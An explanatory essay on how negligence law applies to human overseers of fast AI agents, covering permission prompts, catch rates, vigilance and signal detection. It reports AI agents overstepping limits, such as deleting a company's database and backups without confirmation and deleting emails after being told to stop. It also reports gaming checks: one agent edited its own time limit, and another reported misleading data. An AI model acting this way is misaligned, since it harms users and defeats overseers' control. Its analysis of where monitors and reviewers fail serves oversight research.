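# What a Reasonable Human Overseer of an AI System Can Be Expected to Catch

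## Human overseers, fast AI agents and the law of negligence

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person can check what the system does and stop it when it goes wrong. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Agents are especially hard to oversee because many act faster than anyone can read. The overseer is the person assigned to approve, watch or review what the system does. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use and assigns the overseer. One company may be both developer and deployer.

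When an AI agent destroys something valuable, people will ask whether its overseer should have caught it. Negligence law, which deals with harm caused by carelessness, has answered this kind of question for drivers, doctors and many others whose attention lapsed. Three of its tools are relevant to overseers. The reasonable person standard compares the defendant with a reasonably careful person in the same circumstances. The Hand formula requires a precaution when its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The sudden emergency doctrine makes allowance for the lack of time to think in an unexpected crisis.

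### What an AI agent does

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls language models "copilots" because they produce content when a user asks for it, and agents "autopilots" because they act towards a goal with little human involvement. For example, an agent told to conduct market research draws up a plan and carries it out using search engines, spreadsheets and other tools.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) trace this ability to two components. A language model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, and an "action layer" carries them out in files, websites, databases and other connected software. The user therefore delegates both the work and the choice of how to do it. The plan can depart from what the user meant, and the actions can depart from the plan. Passi and Singh give the example of a system for automating scientific research that Sakana AI introduced in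 2024. When experiments exceeded the time limit that testers had set for each one, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have tried to make the experiments run faster. Passi and Singh expect better agents to fail less often but still fail, and think an agent that nearly always works can be harder to oversee because its user grows complacent.

A single mistake by an AI agent can do damage within seconds. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, and then its backups. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent did not request confirmation first (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*). The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Two days after the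 incident, Crane confirmed that the data had been recovered.

### Three forms of oversight

An overseer can come in before an action, during it or after it.

Approval happens before the agent acts. The agent stops and issues a permission prompt, a request for the overseer to approve or refuse a single action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to do this by default before running a command or modifying a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and approve 97% of the prompts. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. But in Anthropic's own experiment, paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only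 13.6% of the time.

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code for individual and team customers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for permission after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business and its customers depend on.

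Watching means following a live record of the agent's actions as it works and interrupting if something looks wrong. Specialists call this being "on the loop". In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use that phrase for a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary, and "in the loop" for a person who takes an active part in the system's operation. Some watchers can only stop the agent. Chiodo and colleagues call this "trivial monitoring", although they accept that the power to stop may be crucial for safety.

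Users of coding agents have been moving from checking each action towards monitoring the agent as it works. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's usage data, reports that experienced users check fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often when something seems unusual. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that with the automated check switched on, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

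An overseer has to notice a problem and have some means of acting on it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email account and told it to suggest deletions but wait for her approval. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent began deleting emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, seems to have had even less chance to intervene. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports that Crane was monitoring the agent when the deletion happened and could do nothing about it.

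Review comes after the agent has finished, which is too late to prevent irreversible harm. The overseer checks the result and, ideally, the steps that led to it. Passi and Singh describe a laboratory test in which an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's figures fell within the accepted range, and the researchers discovered only by retracing its steps that it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group. Retracing steps can require a lot of reading. In another of their examples, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

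Passi and Singh divide oversight a little differently, treating approval as one part of monitoring and adding "steering", the limits and instructions that people set before the agent starts. For a question of negligence, it is better to keep approval and watching apart, because they give the overseer different amounts of time. An agent that has issued a permission prompt waits for the answer, so the overseer can take as long as a proper check requires, whereas an agent working under observation carries on while the overseer checks.

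### The elements of negligence

A person who sues for negligence, the plaintiff, must ordinarily prove four things about the defendant. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets them out, and they come to this:

- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff an obligation to take care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than the law required.
- Causation: the injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link between the two was direct enough. Defendants usually answer only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated.
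- Damage: the plaintiff suffered an injury of a kind that courts recognise.

Modern courts tend to define the duty of care broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, observes that in most cases nobody contests it. His paper is about developers, but he notes that the same theory would apply to careless users of AI. Similarly, under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often consult but need not follow, a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care (quoted in Whitfield & Eddy, *New Duty and Causation Analysis*).

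An overseer who approves a harmful action contributes to the risk. One who merely watches may also have a duty to step in, even though some courts have found that a passer-by has no duty to rescue a stranger. Choi lists exceptions for people who contributed to the danger or took on a duty to deal with it. Someone who set the agent running, or who accepted the job of watching it, fits those exceptions much better than a passer-by does.

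A negligence claim can fail because of the type of damage, however careless the overseer was. Courts readily compensate bodily injury and property damage, but they have been less willing to hear claims for purely economic loss, such as lost revenue. A claim by a customer who lost only a few days' business while a database was down might therefore fail. A claim can also fail on causation if the harm would have happened even with the overseer's perfect attention.

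If the loss is one the courts recognise and a refusal from the overseer would have prevented it, the dispute is about breach. The parties agree that the overseer had to take some care but disagree about how much. A claim against the deployer can depend on the same question, since an employer may be liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work. Whether the deployer or the developer was itself careless is a separate question. It matters because people with little real control over a system can end up being blamed for its failures.

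In the United States, negligence law is mostly state law, and judges made much of it case by case, but the states largely share its main structure. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, counted every state as following the four-element account, "with perhaps two exceptions". States differ more in how they apply the elements. In *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018), a case about asbestos exposure in workers' homes, the Arizona Supreme Court's majority rejected the Restatement's approach to duty and held that a plaintiff must prove a duty in every negligence case.

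Other common-law countries use similar tests. English law is covered in detail in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a 2026 legal statement that carries weight but does not bind the courts. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, its main conclusion is that existing doctrines are flexible enough for disputes about AI, so a claimant in negligence must show a duty of care, a breach of it and a loss that the breach caused. Whether a deployer is liable under English law for what an AI system does autonomously depends in part on how closely someone supervised the system, or should have, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*.

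### Judging afterwards and deciding in advance

A court applies the tests for breach to past conduct, to decide whether one person must pay for another's loss. A deployer, regulator or insurer can apply the same tests beforehand, to decide what to require of overseers. Both uses fit the purposes of negligence law, which include deterring careless conduct as well as compensating its victims. Deterrence depends on people being able to tell in advance what care they owe.

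Governments have begun to set such duties. Singapore's IMDA, the government body responsible for digital industries, says organisations that use AI agents should define checkpoints where a human must approve the agent's actions, for instance before high-stakes or irreversible ones, and should regularly audit whether the human oversight still works. Choi thinks that in a later lawsuit, compliance with official AI standards could be persuasive evidence of reasonable care but not automatic proof of it.

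A court also judges a single action knowing that it did harm, while a rule-maker must set the level of care for thousands of actions without knowing which will do harm. The rule therefore requires the same effort for the harmless actions as for the dangerous one. The court and the rule-maker should still arrive at the same level of care. If an overseer did everything a sound rule would have required, the harm that followed does not make the overseer's conduct careless.

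### The engineer and the deleted database

Consider an invented case. An engineer supervises a coding agent that issues permission prompts throughout the working day. The engineer is the overseer, and the company that employs the engineer and uses the agent is the deployer. The figures are invented too:

| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts per day | 120 |
| Share of prompts that are dangerous | 1 in 4,000 |
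| Cost of a dangerous action | $50,000 |
| Cost of the engineer's time | $90 an hour |
| Time for a glance at a prompt | 5 seconds |
| Time for a careful check | 60 seconds |

One day the engineer approves the 80th prompt, and the agent deletes a customer database.

All of this is plausible. A load of 120 prompts is within the range Anthropic gives for real users, and PocketOS lost its database to an agent doing a routine task. The share of dangerous prompts and the size of the loss will vary widely between workplaces, so a deployer with better figures of its own should use them.

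In a second version of the case, the agent issues no prompts. It takes 20 actions a minute, and each appears in a live log on the engineer's screen. The deletion appears in the log like any other action and becomes final 4 seconds later.

The first engineer could have spent a minute or more on the 80th prompt, but had already dealt with 79 that day and had 40 left. The second engineer had 4 seconds. In both cases, the database was lost while the engineer was at the desk. What could a reasonably careful person in that position have noticed and stopped? How much of that can a rule written before the agent starts, or a judgment given a year later, fairly require?

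## Deciding which reasonable person the overseer is compared with

Under the reasonable person standard, the outcome for the engineer who approved the 80th prompt depends on which facts about the engineer count as part of the circumstances. Hardly anyone can fail the test if tiredness, inexperience and bad instructions all count, but if none of them do, the standard may be higher than any human can meet.

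### Where the standard comes from

The leading case, *Vaughan v. Menlove*, came before an English court in 1837. Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land, and for five weeks people warned him that it might catch fire. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through the hay, which may have made matters worse. The stack caught fire, and the flames spread through his barn and stables and destroyed two cottages that Vaughan owned.

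Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have considered only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and that he should not be held liable for the misfortune of lacking the highest intelligence. The judges disagreed. Chief Justice Tindal thought that a standard tied to each person's judgment would vary as much as the length of people's feet, and he kept the existing standard, which was the caution that a man of ordinary prudence would use. The same argument would also fail for an overseer who sincerely believed that a glance was enough.

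The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes gave two reasons for this approach in *The Common Law* (1881). Courts cannot accurately measure one person's powers and limitations. People who live together also need to rely on a certain average of conduct, and a neighbour who is born hasty and awkward does as much damage as one who is careless. Holmes made exceptions for young children and for distinct defects that anyone can recognise, such as blindness.

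He also thought that people must be able to know a legal standard before they act, so courts should use their experience to replace the general duty to be prudent with specific rules. He made an exception where the right practice is changing quickly, as in some kinds of medical treatment. The oversight of AI agents is changing quickly too, as Claude Code's move away from permission prompts shows.

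The modern American version of the reasonable person standard is in three sections of the Restatement (Third) of Torts. Section 3 defines negligence as a failure to exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances, and makes the three factors in the Hand formula the main considerations. Section 11 covers disability, and section 12 covers special skill.

### Shared limits and personal failings

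Under section 11, a court compares a physically disabled person with a reasonably careful person who has the same disability. Justia's *Standard of Care for Physically Disabled Person* (2003) is a jury instruction that sets out the same test. An adult's mental or emotional disability does not change the standard, and being clumsy, forgetful or slow to understand ordinarily does not change it either. Critics find this difference hard to defend because people may have no more control over a mental disability than over a physical one.

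A person who knows they have a limitation may have to take extra precautions. In *Poyner v. Loftus* (1997), which appears in Open Casebook's *Week 2 Breach in particular circumstances*, a legally blind man who could see six to eight feet ahead was walking along a raised platform in Washington, DC. He expected a row of bushes to stop him at the edge, but one bush was missing. When someone called his name, he turned his head, kept walking, and fell. The court compared him with a careful person who had the same disability and still found him negligent, because he had no cane or guide dog and had looked away at the critical moment.

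The same reasoning can apply to limits of attention. Nobody can study 20 actions a minute, and an overseer is not careless for being unable to. But an overseer who knows this and still starts the agent without a filter or a way to slow it down is in much the same position as Poyner walking without a cane.

Poyner was suing over his own injury, and courts may be kinder to people in that position. Dorfman (2017), in *Negligence and Accommodation*, argues that courts hold defendants to a fixed amount of care but generally judge plaintiffs by their own capacities. Defendants get some allowance, though, for an incapacity they don't know about. In the 1997 English case *Mansfield v Weetabix* (e-lawresources), a lorry driver crashed into a shop because a tumour had disturbed his blood sugar. The Court of Appeal compared him with a competent driver who was equally unaware of the condition, and found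 no breach. Lord Justice Leggatt said that ignoring the condition would impose strict liability, meaning liability without carelessness. A tired overseer probably could not use this argument, because people usually know when they are tired. Fading attention is a harder case, because a person may not notice it.

The standard needs no special exception for limits that everyone has, because the reasonable person has them too. If no attentive human could have read the log entry, understood it and stopped the deletion within 4 seconds, the second engineer was not careless for failing to do so.

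A reasonable overseer may have to do more than most overseers do. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, points out that the reasonable person is not the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. The high approval rate for permission prompts shows what people do, but to lower the standard, an overseer needs evidence of what people can do when they try. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who usually missed the planted command, could be evidence of either, depending on how hard the testers tried.

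### Four overseers

A member of the public who uses an agent at home to tidy a family's shared files should be compared with a careful ordinary user, who reads plain warnings and understands what deleting a file means but cannot interpret a database command. The comparison changes if the same person volunteers to run the agent on a charity's donor records. In the High Court of Australia's *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008), Chief Justice Gleeson noted that undertaking an activity without the skill needed to do it safely may itself be negligent. The volunteer's mistake would then be taking on the job, even if no ordinary user could have understood the prompt that led to the damage.

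Trained professionals have to use their training. Section 12 treats skills and knowledge beyond those of most people as circumstances that a court should take into account. *Ronald J. Dakter v. Dale L. Cavallino*, a Wisconsin case about a professional truck driver, allows jurors to consider a person's superior skill when it enables that person to avoid injuring others, but the duty is still one of ordinary care. *A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin* similarly describes special knowledge as something to add to the ordinary framework. A database engineer should therefore recognise a command that drops a table, even though a sales manager looking at the same screen might not.

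Choi expects the standard to vary with the work in AI development as well. A court might compare someone who builds models with a person who has the equivalent of a doctorate, and someone who cleans training data with a school or college graduate. Neither would have to keep up with cutting-edge research. Courts usually give doctors and lawyers further protection by judging them against the established customs of their profession, including those of a respectable minority. Overseers of AI agents don't yet have a profession with established customs. They can point to what others in their industry do, though a court may find a whole industry's custom inadequate, as one did in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

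Courts make the least allowance for beginners. The main English case is *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), summarised by e-lawresources. Mrs Weston was learning to drive with a friend, Mr Nettleship, beside her when she panicked on a bend and failed to straighten the wheel. He grabbed the handbrake and tried to steer, but too late to stop the car hitting a lamp post, which fractured his knee. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent and experienced driver, even though he knew she was a learner. Lord Denning openly gave her insurance as one reason, since it meant she would not bear the loss personally.

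The High Court of Australia took a different view in *Cook v Cook* (1986), holding that a learner driver owed the supervising passenger only the care expected of an inexperienced driver. It abandoned that rule in *Imbree*, where an unlicensed 16-year-old had overturned a car on a gravel road and left his supervisor tetraplegic. Gleeson observed that four judges in the lower courts had tried to apply the "inexperienced driver" standard to these facts and reached four different results. A separate standard for new overseers would likely be just as hard to apply consistently.

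Courts are also reluctant to relax the standard for people in charge of powerful machines. In *Robinson v. Lindsay* (1979), also reprinted by Open Casebook, the Supreme Court of Washington held a 13-year-old driving a snowmobile to the standard of an adult. The court reasoned that such machines are physically dangerous, so the case is less useful where an agent can damage only data. Still, a new employee who can approve changes to a live system should not expect much allowance for being new.

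The learner-driver cases are also about supervisors. Mr Nettleship and the passenger in *Imbree* were both overseeing someone who might do something dangerous at any moment, and both tried to intervene. The English court held Mr Nettleship partly responsible and halved his damages. In *Imbree* the trial judge put the supervisor's share at 30%, and the three judges of the Court of Appeal put it at one half or two thirds. They applied the lower standard to the driver, so their figures are a poor guide to later cases. But the figures do show that judges can agree a supervisor should have done more and still disagree widely about how much more.

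The fourth overseer is an employee whose only instruction is to click "approve". If the prompt reads "Run migration 0047?" and the employee cannot find out what that does, a careful person in that job would click too. But a careful person who read that the agent was about to permanently erase every customer record would stop and ask somebody, despite the instruction. The instruction reduces how much the employee has to understand, but it does not excuse ignoring a danger that anyone could see.

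If the employee was not negligent, the plaintiff who lost the data has to show that the deployer itself was careless, for example by putting an untrained person at a checkpoint that needed a trained one. Training overseers raises the standard they must meet, but a deployer gains little by leaving them untrained, because the plaintiff's obvious argument is then that the deployer chose its staff carelessly.

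### Lapses of attention

Menlove had five weeks to think about his haystack. An overseer who knew how to check prompts, and meant to, may have failed to check one bad prompt among 120 without making any decision about it.

In *Why Are People Negligent?* (1988), the American law professor Mark Grady distinguishes durable precautions, which last once someone has taken them, from nondurable ones, which people must repeat. A hospital buys a dialysis machine once, but its staff must check the machine every time they use it. Perfect consistency would take more effort than it is worth, so even people who take a sensible amount of care will sometimes forget. Courts tend to treat the forgotten check as negligence anyway, since they can rarely tell a careful person's occasional lapse from a careless person's habit. Grady concludes that part of what courts call negligence is really strict liability.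 Better technology can save lives and still increase the number of negligence claims, because new machines require more checks and people will sometimes forget them.

A permission prompt is a clear example of a nondurable precaution. The engineer's 120 prompts a day come to 30,000 in a year of 250 working days. If the engineer checked 99% of them carefully, which would be remarkable, the chance of getting through a day without a lapse would be about 30% (0.99^120), and there would be about 300 lapses a year. Only 1 prompt in 4,000 is dangerous, so a lapse would coincide with a dangerous prompt about once every 13 years. The court would then see only the prompt that went unchecked and the database that was deleted as a result.

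Grady's explanation for why courts are so severe is less convincing for overseers than for drivers. Nobody records how often a driver glances at the mirror, but software can record every approval and how long it took. A court could compare the fatal approval with thousands of others. A person can stare at a prompt for a minute without taking it in, but the records could still help distinguish an isolated lapse from a habit of approving everything.

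Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat, who study the economics of law, take up the same problem in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents* (2014). They start from the fact that people don't choose to have a lapse, but can choose how much effort to put into making lapses less likely, for instance by sleeping properly before a long drive. The difficulty for a court is that the lapse is usually much easier to prove than the effort. For an overseer, the equivalent efforts include taking breaks and turning off other notifications. The deployer controls many of them, such as limiting the number of prompts and the length of the shift.

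A rule that treats every lapse as a breach may or may not amount to strict liability, depending partly on whether one looks at a single prompt or the whole year. The engineer could have prevented the loss from the 80th prompt by checking it. But no realistic amount of care would have prevented every lapse in 30,000 prompts, so some liability over the year is unavoidable.

It also depends on how well a careful check works. The engineer gets an average of 7.5 dangerous prompts a year. The table assumes that the engineer carefully checks 99% of them and that every dangerous action that goes through causes a loss.

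| Share of dangerous prompts a careful check would catch | Losses per year | Losses per year that a check would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 60% | 3.045 | 0.045 |

Under strict liability, the engineer would pay for all the losses in the middle column. If every lapse is a breach, the engineer pays only for those in the last column, because the others would have happened even with a careful check. When checks are perfect, the engineer pays the same amount under both rules. When checks catch 60% of dangerous prompts, the rule against lapses covers about 1.5% of the losses. So a rule that is strict about lapses can still make the engineer pay for far less than strict liability for everything the agent does.

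Courts impose liability for brief lapses. Gleeson noted in *Imbree* that momentary inattention can cause harm that few motorists could afford to pay for, and the damages in that case exceeded A$9.5 million. He thought that without insurance the law would be intolerably harsh on drivers, but he did not accept insurance as a reason for choosing the standard. Drivers must carry insurance, but overseers generally have no equivalent of their own. An employed overseer depends on the employer or its insurer to pay.

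In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré defended holding people to standards they cannot always meet. People take credit for the good results of what they do, even when luck played a part, so Honoré thought it fair that they bear the bad results too. He considered this fair only if the system treats everyone alike and the person has enough general ability to succeed most of the time, and so to gain more than they lose.

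That is a reasonable defence of liability for drivers, who benefit from driving, but it works less well for employed overseers. The deployer gets most of the benefit of a fast agent, while the person clicking "approve" gets a wage and most of the blame. Honoré's condition about ability also rules out holding the second engineer liable if nobody could usually stop a deletion within 4 seconds. A court may well call the first engineer's lapse a breach, but if the engineer's record is otherwise good, the case for making the deployer bear the cost is much stronger than the case for blaming the engineer.

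### Selbst's argument that negligence fits AI badly

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, has a more basic objection to judging the people who use AI by this standard. He mainly discusses systems that recommend a decision to a person, such as a doctor or a financial adviser. These systems are valuable because they find patterns that people cannot see, but this also means that users often cannot tell when a recommendation is wrong, so the mistake is not reasonably foreseeable. Working with machines also exposes people's physical and mental limits. Since negligence requires harm that greater care could have avoided, users will often escape liability and the people they injure will get nothing. Even if AI reduces the total number of injuries, the remaining victims might be less able to win compensation in court.

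New technology usually causes this sort of difficulty only until courts learn what careful use looks like. Selbst doubts that time will be enough with AI, because companies keep their systems secret, the systems behave differently in different settings, and development moves too fast. He thinks legislation may have to require systems that people can interpret, or victims may need another way to get compensation.

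The best reply on foreseeability is that nobody has to predict the exact mistake. Choi argues that the precise manner of injury is unimportant if developers should have foreseen its general nature. The same reasoning can apply to users. An engineer who gives an agent permission to delete databases can realise that it might delete the wrong one without knowing which command will go wrong. Agents also differ from the systems Selbst had in mind. A wrong diagnosis can look exactly like a right one, but someone with the right training and enough time can at least recognise the deletion of a live database as a deletion.

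But a general danger requires general precautions, such as separate backups and narrower permissions. An engineer who knows that about 1 prompt in 4,000 is dangerous still doesn't know which one. The reply is therefore strongest against whoever decided what the agent could access, and weaker against someone who only answered its prompts.

It does even less to answer the point about human capacity. The best response to that point is to look at earlier decisions, as the court did when it asked why Poyner had no cane. Someone chose the agent's speed, its permissions and the person who would watch it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, accept that an agent's autonomy can hide what its user or deployer could have foreseen. They propose that courts trace such choices by examining how the agent pursues goals, what it predicts and what safeguards it has, then use the answers to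 work out which people were at fault. In the second engineer's case, that evidence might support a claim against the deployer for letting the agent delete a database with 4 seconds' notice, but it could not show that the engineer was able to stop the deletion.

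## Measuring what attentive people catch

The engineer who approved the 80th prompt could argue that any careful person might have missed it. That is partly a question of fact, and in 2026 several groups of researchers tested it by showing people dangerous or faulty work by AI agents and measuring the catch rate, which is the share that people notice and stop. The rates ranged from about 5% to just over 80%, so someone could support almost any conclusion about the engineer by citing one figure without considering how it was measured.

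### Catch rates and false alarms

A catch rate needs to be reported with the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions that the overseer refuses. An overseer who refused every action would catch every harmful one but be useless.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well a person can tell good from bad separately from how readily the person objects. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the theory to people who make decisions with an AI system's help and warns that the usual accuracy measures can hide a change in how much evidence people require.

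The standard version, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, can be pictured as an impression of danger that each action makes on the overseer. Dangerous actions make a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so the bell curves for dangerous and harmless actions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At zero, the overseer is guessing. The overseer objects when an impression is strong enough to pass a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more dangerous actions at the price of more false alarms. Two percentages are enough to work out d′:

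d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) report both percentages in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 actions by an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In their main example, the user lets the agent send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, but the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows several steps earlier. Each group of 20 volunteers saw a different display. The second-to-last column is calculated from the percentages.

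| What the overseer saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

More information made people better at telling forbidden actions from permitted ones, and also more willing to object. The benefit of rearranging the facts is uncertain, because the plausible range for the difference between the last two displays includes zero. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions.

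People with no software background can do about as well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that 34 of them decided whether to approve each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. They blocked those seven 59.6% of the time and refused about 6% of the necessary actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They spent roughly 8 seconds on each prompt. Some of the misses may be disagreements about what counts as overreach. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call raises the catch rate to 67.6%.

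An overseer can't object to something the approval prompt leaves out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes the ability to detect the relevant cues the first condition of successful monitoring. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. However carefully overseers read that prompt, they would have to open the script to see what it does.

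### Why people miss rare faults

Half of the actions in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were bad, whereas only one in 4,000 of the engineer's prompts is dangerous. Rarity can lower the catch rate even if the person's knowledge and effort stay the same, because people set their threshold for flagging a problem partly by how often they expect one.

Take an overseer with a d′ of 1.8 who wants to be right as often as possible and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If p is the share of actions that are dangerous, this overseer should object only when the evidence favours danger by more than (1 − p)/p to 1. The catch rate is then:

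Φ(d′/2 − ln((1 − p)/p) / d′)

where Φ gives the share of the bell curve that lies below a point.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 82% | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | 37% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.01% | almost 0 |

At 1 in 4,000, a person who approves everything is right 99.975% of the time, and hardly any impression of danger is strong enough to outweigh those odds. The overseer should refuse more readily if a missed danger does more harm than a needless refusal, and should return to the threshold in the top row if it does 3,999 times as much. At that threshold, the overseer refuses 18% of the harmless prompts, or about 22 a day in the engineer's case, and makes some 900 needless refusals for every real catch. That is more than most engineers would keep up or their employers would want.

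Real people do not follow the formula exactly, but their errors shift in the direction it predicts. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students had practised with feedback and knew the proportions in advance. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

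When Epping and colleagues took the majority vote of up to seven students, the miss rate in the 10% series rose because each student was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to catch it. A deployer could instead let any single reviewer stop the agent. Two reviewers who each miss 51.1% would together miss about 26% if their mistakes were unrelated, but people who do the same job under the same conditions tend to make the same mistakes. Two reviewers would also produce more false alarms.

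Feedback worked better in a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Workers missed fewer cancerous images when half of the practice images mixed in with the unlabelled ones were cancerous. A deployer could do something similar by mixing harmless copies of dangerous prompts into the overseer's work and revealing afterwards which ones they were.

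### One dangerous command in a working session

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment comes closest to the engineer's situation. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run, and 143 testers refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts.

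Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937 of them. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 5.2% of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. Together, the testers and the check stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, against 89.0% for the check alone. If their failures had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the commands that the check missed, but they caught six. The commands that were hard for the check to catch seem to have been hard for people too, so a deployer cannot estimate the combination's safety by multiplying the two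 miss rates.

People do sometimes catch what the check misses. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorised. The sample included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so it can't show how often people catch such actions. The results are still consistent with Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes changes by hand. The check raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, a far lower rate than people had in the other experiments.

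The experiment with testers is limited evidence about the engineer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic, which was arguing for the automated check, also did not publish the testers' false alarm rate, so readers cannot tell whether the testers missed the danger or noticed it and did not bother to object.

Behaviour outside the experiment suggests that people are willing to object in the right setting. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, which explain in words what it intends to do and usually arrive before the work begins. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% is not a catch rate.

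Anthropic's data also show that users shift from approving actions to interrupting as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions rise from about 5% to about 9% of the agent's work steps. This shift may be a sensible use of limited attention, but the data measure how often users interrupt, not how many dangers they stop, so they don't show whether experienced users catch more.

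The fall in refusals during Anthropic's experiment resembles one of the oldest findings about attention. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem of radar operators missing faint signals during long watches. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and to report the occasional double step. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports that they missed more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for this fall in detection as a person keeps monitoring for rare events.

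The testers were answering prompts in the middle of other work and met only one dangerous command each, so they may have come to expect harmless prompts. After 50 harmless prompts, a person may reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too. This expectation raises the threshold for objecting, whereas fading attention makes it harder to tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Shorter shifts may restore attention, but they won't change the expectations of an overseer who has never seen a dangerous prompt.

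### Faults that pass the visible checks

A dangerous command at least appears on the screen, but a silent defect produces no warning and passes the visible checks, so the overseer has to suspect it before looking for it.

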